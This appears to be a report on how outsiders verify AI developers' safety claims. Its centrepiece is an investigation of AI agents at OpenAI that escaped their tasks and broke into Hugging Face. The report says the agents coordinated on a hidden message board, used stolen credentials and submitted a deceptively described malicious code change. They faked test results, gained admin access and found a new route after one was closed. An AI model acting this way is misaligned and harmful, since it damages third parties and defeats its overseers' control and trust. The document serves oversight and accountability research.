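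Doubts about competitors make the problem worse. Suppose keeping the pact is worth nothing if a competitor is secretly breaking it, while the payoffs from cheating stay the same. A developer that is 80% sure its competitor is keeping the pact would then value keeping it at 2.4 instead of 3, and the chance of detection would have to reach 65% to stop it from cheating. A credible attestation can therefore both deter the developer it covers and reassure the others.

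Some limits on AI development would be very hard to enforce. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that the 1963 test ban treaty covered nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but left out underground ones. From outside, however, a data centre training a successor model looks the same as one answering users' questions. An evaluator inside the company could tell the difference if the company showed it all the records.

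### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of many agreements between competitors, but they automatically condemn some kinds, including price fixing and bare agreements to restrict output. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pact to slow AI development as a restriction on output, and that a good safety reason would probably not save the pact if the court applied the automatic rule.

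In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous work. The court said the law does not allow competitors to decide that competition itself is harmful. European law has a similar rule against agreements that restrict competition, which Alaga and Schuett also identify as an obstacle.

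Exchanging information is risky too. A developer that learns a competitor's training schedule and test results can check the competitor's safety claims, but it can also work out when the competitor will launch a product and how good that product will be. The developer might then delay its own launch without any explicit agreement.

American law gives companies that collaborate partial protection from antitrust claims, known as a safe harbour. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts weigh the benefits of qualifying joint research rather than treating it as automatically illegal, and partners who notify the government face claims for actual losses rather than triple damages. Developers might be able to use the Act for joint research into monitoring AI agents. The law firm Holland & Knight considers existing safe harbours incomplete for agreements on the pace of AI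 development, and thinks companies may need government involvement or new legislation.

An independent auditor can reduce the information that competitors exchange. Three developers could each give the auditor their test results. If one developer's model failed a cybersecurity test, the auditor could tell the other two only that a model had failed, without naming the developer or giving a score. Each of those two would still know that one of its rivals had failed, but it would learn much less than it would from the full results. If each developer then decided for itself how to respond, it would be harder to accuse them of agreeing to slow down.

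Under the mutual auditor scheme, however, the developers promise in advance to pause. Alaga and Schuett, who said they were not experts in antitrust law, expected separate agreements with a third party to avoid the antitrust problem. That seems optimistic given *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). In that case, a cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all of them and asked for minimum ticket prices. They complied, and the Supreme Court upheld a finding of conspiracy without direct evidence that they had agreed among themselves. Developers that each signed with one auditor, knowing that the others had promised the same pause, could face a similar accusation. Using an auditor would limit what they learned about each other, but it would not make a joint restriction on output lawful.

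*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged the problem and asked for an antitrust waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. A waiver would make it easier for the leading companies to protect their position while claiming to protect the public.

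Legislation would avoid the need for competitors to agree with each other. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes Amodei calling regulation the most effective way to set the pace because it would also cover companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", but argues that costly rules would still favour large companies over new ones. In a second essay, Amodei called for legislation that included independently audited risk reports. The blogger thezvi supports the idea in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but doubts that lawmakers could specify a report that a determined company could not game.

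Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to the Los Angeles Times. He is right about many measures. A developer can admit evaluators, monitor its models more closely or delay a release without asking its competitors to do the same. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, similarly dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily and prove that they weren't just seeking rules that favoured them.

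OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, said that the company was already pacing its own development and releases. A competitor deciding whether to do the same could ask an evaluator to confirm that a particular training run had stopped on a particular date. The evaluator would find it much harder to determine how fast OpenAI would otherwise have gone.

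## Outside investigators after the Hugging Face break-in, 2026

A developer can also call in outsiders after an incident to help establish what happened. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had not intended this, and disclosed its agents' role on 21 July.

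According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two research organisations for an outside analysis: METR, a non-profit that evaluates what AI systems can do and what risks they pose, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The report was a retrospective attestation, a statement about what the agents had done between two past dates.

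### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, joined them under contract. They took no fee from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the evidence. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It therefore did not depend on OpenAI's money, but it needed the company's permission to see any of the evidence.

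The investigators planned a single two-day visit at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, bringing the total to six days, and they spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each set of records. They also could not question the internal research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted.

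The investigators worked mainly from transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and from an improvised message board where the agents left notes for each other. OpenAI first shared about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the board. By the last visit, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files.

### Were the records complete?

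OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and the investigators could not tell what that search had missed. On their second visit, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could identify the agents behind only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

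The investigators had already asked for broader records on 3 August. OpenAI at first chose to go ahead without those records because assembling them would take much longer, and the investigators agreed as long as they could describe the gap. But after the tracing exercise, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had.

This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more to a likely author. If the agents in their set had written only 95% of the messages, the investigators would have had about a 4% chance of tracing 99 or more. They concluded that these agents were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had gaps, so the records captured only a little over 90% of that activity.

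The inspectors in Iraq had no second list like this to check the government's declarations against. Even so, the check could not reveal an agent that took part without writing on the board. The investigators found that agents had also exchanged messages elsewhere, though probably only a small share.

### What the investigators found

OpenAI had given each agent a hacking exercise with an automatic scorer, but many of the exercises were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them communicated through the board, and about 700 joined the attack. The internal research model powered roughly 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, powered the rest. Agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this very rarely stopped them.

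| Finding | How the investigators reached it | Their caveat |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents communicated | Searched for transcripts that mentioned the board, then traced messages to their authors | A small number of agents may be missing |
| About 700 joined the attack | Had an AI model classify every transcript | An estimate that includes preparatory work |
| The main motive was to understand the scorer | Had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour | No time to inspect the labels in detail |
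| Agents faked parts of about 7% of the transcripts | Had an AI model search every transcript | Probably an undercount, though every case they saw was a small test |

The finding about motive is much less certain than the number of agents. Of the 100 agents, 97 showed interest in the scorer, but 89 also showed interest in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The AI model classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or records as the main motive for about 30. These motives are hard to separate because a record of an earlier attempt might contain both an answer and clues about the scoring. An agent's written reasoning may also not fully explain why it acted.

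### AI agents as readers of the evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 150 hours to read a transcript of three million tokens, or roughly 2.25 million words. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take almost a hundred working years. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which sorted the transcripts, picked out passages for people to check and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

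The investigators could test some of this work. The transcripts did not give a time for each action, so the investigators and their AI agents estimated the times from clock readings that happened to appear in the transcripts. They then hid about 139,000 known times, one by one, and compared each with its estimate. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours. OpenAI supplied 20 exact times as a further check. Judgements about an agent's motives could not be checked this way, because nobody had the correct answers.

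Wijk and colleagues list three problems with relying on AI readers, one of which is that the readers make mistakes. One reader left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

The AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. The first AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reader to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning.

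Finally, the AI readers might have lied. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it would cover for other agents. They noticed no lies but were not confident they would have caught one.

A second model from another developer might have caught some of these errors, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model read its confidential records.

### How OpenAI's account compares

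OpenAI published its own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) on the same day. It agrees that two models took part, that the internal one did most of the damage, and that impossible tasks contributed. Both reports found little evidence that the agents were trying to deceive people rather than automatic graders.

The agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both rely on OpenAI's records. OpenAI also drew on the outside investigation for its report, and the investigators took some technical details of the intrusion from OpenAI and Hugging Face. Hugging Face is a more independent source because it detected the break-in on its own systems. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials in response to the break-in.

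The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI wrote that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", which matches what Fortune (2026) had reported in July. Wijk and colleagues thought that understanding the scorer was the stronger motive. The difference is partly one of emphasis, because many agents showed an interest in both.

The two reports also seem to disagree about tampering. OpenAI said that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders or monitors use, but the investigators found faked results in transcripts OpenAI had given them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use logs other than those transcripts, but neither report makes this clear. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

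### What OpenAI left out of scope

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well OpenAI conducted its own investigation, or its planned fixes. A competitor or a government would need to know about all three before relying on OpenAI's tests in future.

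Readers have mainly OpenAI's word on these matters. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported OpenAI's admission that it had missed several warnings. In late May, for example, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about the agents, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. These admissions are credible because they embarrass OpenAI, but METR and Redwood had no mandate to check whether OpenAI had disclosed every missed warning.

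OpenAI claimed that its new monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It said outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, had helped validate its key findings. However, CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers rather than reporting to the public.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased other passages. They state at the start of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They could have withheld that statement if OpenAI had insisted on hiding something important.

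The investigators also say they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. One commenter on the copy posted to the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have access and editorial independence like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates air crashes, and suggested requiring this by law after serious incidents.

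### What a fuller investigation would cover

METR had set out a more ambitious plan on 28 July, the day before its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to find out whether particular training runs had encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address the causes. It acknowledged that this could take weeks or months and said a narrower investigation could establish basic facts sooner.

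The work at OpenAI was of the narrower kind and did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to METR, its president, Chris Painter, addressed industry-wide patterns and ways to anticipate future incidents in written testimony to the US Senate on 30 September.

### Why a past event is easier to attest than the next one

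The investigators arrived after the attack was over, so their presence could not have improved anyone's behavior during it. They could also re-examine the same events with better records, and twice corrected their first conclusions by doing so. By contrast, an attester who reports on a developer's continuing practice has to assume that the developer acts the same way on days the attester does not observe.

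The account still depends on the surviving records. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the message board, and OpenAI did not copy the messages until the next day. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out.

Even a complete account of one incident may contain little information about the next. In early July, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of an internal server. It shut the server down, blocked the route they had used and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. On 8 July, agents got onto the internet through a different flaw, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face. An outsider could have truthfully attested on 7 July that OpenAI had closed the first route.

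Cotra, giving her personal view in Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. That forecast goes beyond what she and her colleagues attested. To estimate the chance of another break-in, an investigator would need to know how often agents attempt one and how often the new safeguards stop them. An investigator can't estimate those rates from one incident, especially one discovered because the victim noticed it. Evaluators would have to collect that evidence while the developer was running its tests.

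## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to its internal systems. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. These embedded evaluators can examine a developer's safety practices as they are used, whereas METR and Redwood had to reconstruct the Hugging Face break-in from records weeks later.

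Outsiders had already been testing the companies' models for years. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let independent evaluators test early versions of its models before release. Those tests, like the ones OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025, mainly showed what a model would do when prompted. An embedded evaluator may also learn how the company trains its models, how its staff use them before release and what its monitoring misses.

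### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. It would instead show the information to evaluators, who would publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. It said evaluators should understand how tests can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. They should also hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

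METR's team can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may talk to the team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and details of its models' architecture. It cannot veto METR's reports on its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove information in a few categories defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thought a removal was justified, without revealing what was removed.

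Anthropic compared this arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike METR, which is there at Anthropic's invitation, bank examiners work for an authority that can demand records and punish the bank.

METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. A Reuters report published by the broadcaster CNA describes the other two. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public.

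SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. If Anthropic approved only favourable reviews, every published review from this tier would be favourable, however careful the reviewers were. There is no sign that Anthropic has done this. SecureBio has already published a pilot review of the previous risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the current review.

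Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, to test its models and attack their safeguards. In December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture announced a partnership to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude and help large companies adopt it. Accenture is big enough not to depend on this partnership, so it may meet Anthropic's own standard of independence. But it earns money when its clients adopt Claude, which gives it a reason to be lenient that METR lacks.

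### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms at length. Each of the four organisations has a different task.

Apollo will assess four claims about whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developer's intentions. The claims are that training did not encourage such subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim is about past events, so Apollo can check it against records if they are complete. The fourth is harder to check because it is partly a prediction about future models.

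Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will examine OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour to see how well they reflect what the models do. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI says METR will set its own priorities there and can search for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

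Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training. It will publish some of what it learns but will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public will learn less from it than from an evaluator that reports mainly to outsiders.

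The table compares METR's access at Anthropic with Apollo's and Transluce's at OpenAI.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | A team whose members OpenAI must approve |
| Period | Under way by 15 October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Open to the evaluator | Internal tools on a par with those of Anthropic's risk assessors | Relevant code, data and training results, and unfinished versions of models | A handful of models, their written reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts |
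| Closed or restricted | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and dates | Anything further that OpenAI declines to share |
| Contact with employees | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Employees whom OpenAI has authorised; Apollo can suggest others | Published terms mention only a contact for disputes |
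| What the company can remove | Information in narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator can say about limits | Whether it thought each redaction was justified | How redactions affect its conclusions | What access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

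Apollo's terms also let OpenAI withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI agreed not to withhold or redact anything just because it was unfavourable. That promise is useful, but Apollo can enforce it only if it knows what OpenAI is withholding.

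*How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. Transluce is not taking payment for its pilot either, but OpenAI will cover its computing costs and provide devices and workspace. Unlike the auditors under Gujarat's old system, METR and Transluce therefore don't rely on fees from the companies they assess, but they still rely on those companies for access.

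### How far OpenAI's terms fall short of its promise

Sam Altman had promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to employee-like access. Transluce said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access was not comparable. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI had set it up voluntarily, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's commitment.

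Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

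Conversations and messages can contain evidence that official records lack. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, INPO learned how bad the misconduct was only after it insisted on reading staff interviews. An OpenAI employee with a complaint might not approach Apollo if OpenAI would find out.

OpenAI replied to NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce expects to follow its pilot with a fuller assessment and broader access in early 2027, though the two sides have not settled the details. Six weeks of limited access would be a sensible trial if that happens, but as the normal arrangement it would be a poor substitute for the access Altman promised.

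### What Apollo can do with an employee's word

Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI provides a formal attestation or Apollo can establish the finding independently. Here, unlike in earlier sections, "attestation" means that OpenAI vouches for a fact about itself.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI formally confirms it, or if Apollo finds the gap in the system's logs. If OpenAI declines and Apollo lacks the logs, Apollo can only say that OpenAI refused to attest and explain how this limits its conclusions.

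The case for this rule is that the engineer might have misunderstood what happened, and a formal statement would make OpenAI responsible for its accuracy. Accountants also ask for written confirmation, but they can still report what they found if a manager refuses to give it.

Apollo's position is weakest when the employee's account is the only evidence. For example, a manager might have used an unrecorded meeting to tell staff to ignore a warning. Apollo can't establish this from code or training data, and OpenAI would have a strong reason not to confirm it. Readers would learn something from OpenAI's refusal, but not whether the refusal concerned a trivial misunderstanding or a serious failure.

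### What Transluce cannot publish

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its agreement allows it to publish results only about released models. It will send a complete, unredacted version of its findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

This restriction leaves out some of the models that outsiders most need to know about. An internal research model was behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Under these terms, if Transluce had found a warning sign in that model, it could have told OpenAI and the committee but not Hugging Face or the public.

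Transluce can't publish good results about internal models either, so readers can't infer what it found from its silence. Under Apollo's arrangement, by contrast, OpenAI's refusal to confirm a statement at least hints that an employee said something important.

The committee can use the full report to demand changes, which may do more for safety than publication would. But a competitor deciding whether to match OpenAI's safeguards will see only the public version. The competitor could reasonably rely on that version to judge the quality of OpenAI's tests on released models, but not to judge what OpenAI does with newer models in private.

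### The argument over editorial control

In his September essay, Amodei had called for evaluators to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had said that assessors should have "editorial independence". Reuters then reported, in a story carried by The Indian Express, that as recently as 5 October both companies had sought strict control over what evaluators could publish. It cited two people familiar with the negotiations, one of whom said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October, a week before the company announced METR's access.

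Anthropic told Reuters that this description did not accurately reflect all of its discussions. It said evaluators already known to the company controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports, but would redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

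Some of this disagreement was over what counts as control. A company can leave an evaluator's conclusions unchanged and still remove the evidence that would convince a reader. For example, how a company trains a model may be both a valuable secret and the best explanation for why the model misbehaves.

Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test its system for monitoring its agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

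Apollo's and Transluce's later agreements are better in this respect because they allow both organizations to tell readers when OpenAI's restrictions have affected their conclusions. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff and timely publication of assessments. In a separate letter, more than 200 researchers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

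### METR's report on Anthropic's rate of progress

METR's report of 5 November gives an early look at how such terms work in practice. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the work had begun well before the embedded programme and was separate from it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But both involved METR and Anthropic, and METR had unusually deep access for the report.

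METR was investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic had set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people and fifteen interviews. METR looked at data on training, computing power and staff numbers, and at test results for models that Anthropic had not released.

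Their main measurement compared how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025 on an index that combines scores from many tests. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

The result depends on some debatable choices. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-defined tasks, but the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. It gave very little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

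These figures don't establish whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. The estimate of 1.9 is just below two, but the interval extends well above two, and other causes may explain part of the increase. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy as showing that the company had already crossed the threshold. That was her own interpretation, and it goes further than the report's estimate.

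METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate was just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the overall speedup had exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a figure of 1.97.

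Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate but left out how uncertain that estimate was and how close it was to the company's threshold. A competitor relying on the statement might have concluded that Anthropic was well below the threshold. An outsider who had read both versions could correct that impression, which is a good argument for this kind of access.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, a much broader power than it later announced for embedded evaluators. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which reproduces METR's summary in German, includes the warning that readers would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal. METR added a table of important evidence to show what it could and could not discuss.

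McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what was driving the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers speed up too. Both reasons are plausible, and the second is also a safety argument. But Anthropic could have given the same reasons for removing evidence that merely embarrassed it, and readers have only METR's description to tell the difference.

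It is also unclear whether the finding went against Anthropic's interests. Faster progress is worrying if safety work can't keep up, but it may attract investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The finding therefore lacks the extra credibility of an admission that clearly hurts the company.

### How much assurance the arrangements provide

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels give a rough way to compare these arrangements. They range from time-limited audits at level 1 to continuous checks at level 4 that should still work if a company tries to deceive its auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

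Judging by the published terms, Apollo's and Transluce's pilots at OpenAI look closest to level 1, because each has a fixed length and a narrow subject. METR's access at Anthropic might support a level 2 assessment, since it covers the company's practices and internal systems as well as particular models. None of these arrangements comes near level 4. Transluce must ask OpenAI for any further access, and Apollo speaks to employees OpenAI has authorised, so both would struggle to find something OpenAI had deliberately hidden.

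These grades are based on what the terms allow, so the finished work could deserve lower ones. METR might use its access badly, or Anthropic's staff might be less open than the company says they can be.

Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluators' independence, access and transparency. This would help readers compare reports. If one evaluator had interviewed forty employees in private and another had spoken only to staff the company chose, readers would have good reason to trust the first evaluator's report more, even if neither found problems. But AEF-1 cannot make a company provide access, and an evaluator that discloses a serious restriction still has to work under it.

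### Working at more than one company

AI companies worry that embedded evaluators could take their secrets to competitors. Reuters reported that the companies and evaluators had discussed having company staff watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

It is reasonable to worry that an evaluator who had seen Anthropic's training methods might unintentionally reveal something about them at OpenAI. METR also disclosed in August that it had suffered two security incidents earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, though METR believes they obtained no sensitive information in either incident.

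But a rule against working at two companies would make it harder to compare them. Suppose two companies' monitoring systems each have 20 unknown flaws. One evaluator finds 10 at the first company, and a more skilful one finds 18 at the second. A reader of their reports would wrongly conclude that the second company's system was worse. If one evaluator used the same methods at both, it would find roughly the same number at each.

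METR has already done similar work at both companies. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring systems, and METR published an account of the exercise in March. Another employee took part in the three-week exercise at OpenAI that summer. A ban on simultaneous work would have allowed both, because they took place months apart. Such a ban would be a bigger problem for an agreement to slow down, because each developer would need to know that the others were complying at the same time.

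An evaluator can protect secrets in less drastic ways. METR assigns information to one of six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed" (METR, 2026). It could assign different people to each company and let them share only the results needed for a comparison. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer and a public one covering them all, after each developer had approved what non-public information the public report could disclose.

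METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any restriction the companies have adopted evidently doesn't bar an organisation from working with both. It could still bar individual staff from working with both, or bar the organisation from doing so at the same time.

### Companies that choose their own evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI decide who may evaluate them and how much those evaluators see. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. A company might not invite back an evaluator that publishes a harsh report.

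METR's experience is some evidence against this. In May METR (2026) published a review of a section of Anthropic's February risk report and said it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Among other problems, it objected to the small sample and the wording of a staff survey that Anthropic used as evidence. Anthropic gave METR greater access later that year. But METR is well known and has a lot of other funding, and Anthropic would have drawn criticism for dropping it after a bad review. A smaller evaluator with one important client would have less protection.

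Evaluators who take no money from the company achieve part of what central payment did in the Gujarat trial. The trial's random assignment of auditors would be harder to copy, because only a few organisations have the skills to examine a frontier AI developer, and METR is already working with both companies. These organisations are also not interchangeable, since an expert in biological weapons may know little about monitoring AI agents.

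A government or an independent body, rather than the developer, could approve a list of qualified evaluators and pick one for each assessment, after letting the developer object to any real conflict of interest. It would also need to fix the evaluator's term in advance, so that the developer could not end the arrangement after seeing a critical draft.

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI over a redaction, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. The committee is independent of the executives, but it is part of the board of the foundation behind OpenAI. These disputes should also go to an outside reviewer, who could read the passages in confidence and would have less reason to protect OpenAI's reputation. The reviewer could remove details of a training method while keeping the evidence that the method had caused a problem.

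OpenAI cited the White House accord when it announced its four assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord did not require OpenAI to give the assessors more access or to let anyone else choose them.

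## Attesting to AI safety between the United States and China

METR can report on Anthropic's practices because Anthropic gave it access. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has such access to the other country's developers. If the two countries agreed on AI safety rules, each government would mostly have to report to the other on its own companies.

### Vouching for a company the government doesn't run

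A government that vouches for a private developer has to find out what the developer does and then persuade a rival government that it is telling the truth.

The US government is badly placed to find out about American developers' safety practices, because the White House accord does not require any company to show it their auditors' reports. A developer may not know what its own agents have done either. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. If they had attacked a Chinese hospital instead, Washington could not have told Beijing during that week who was responsible.

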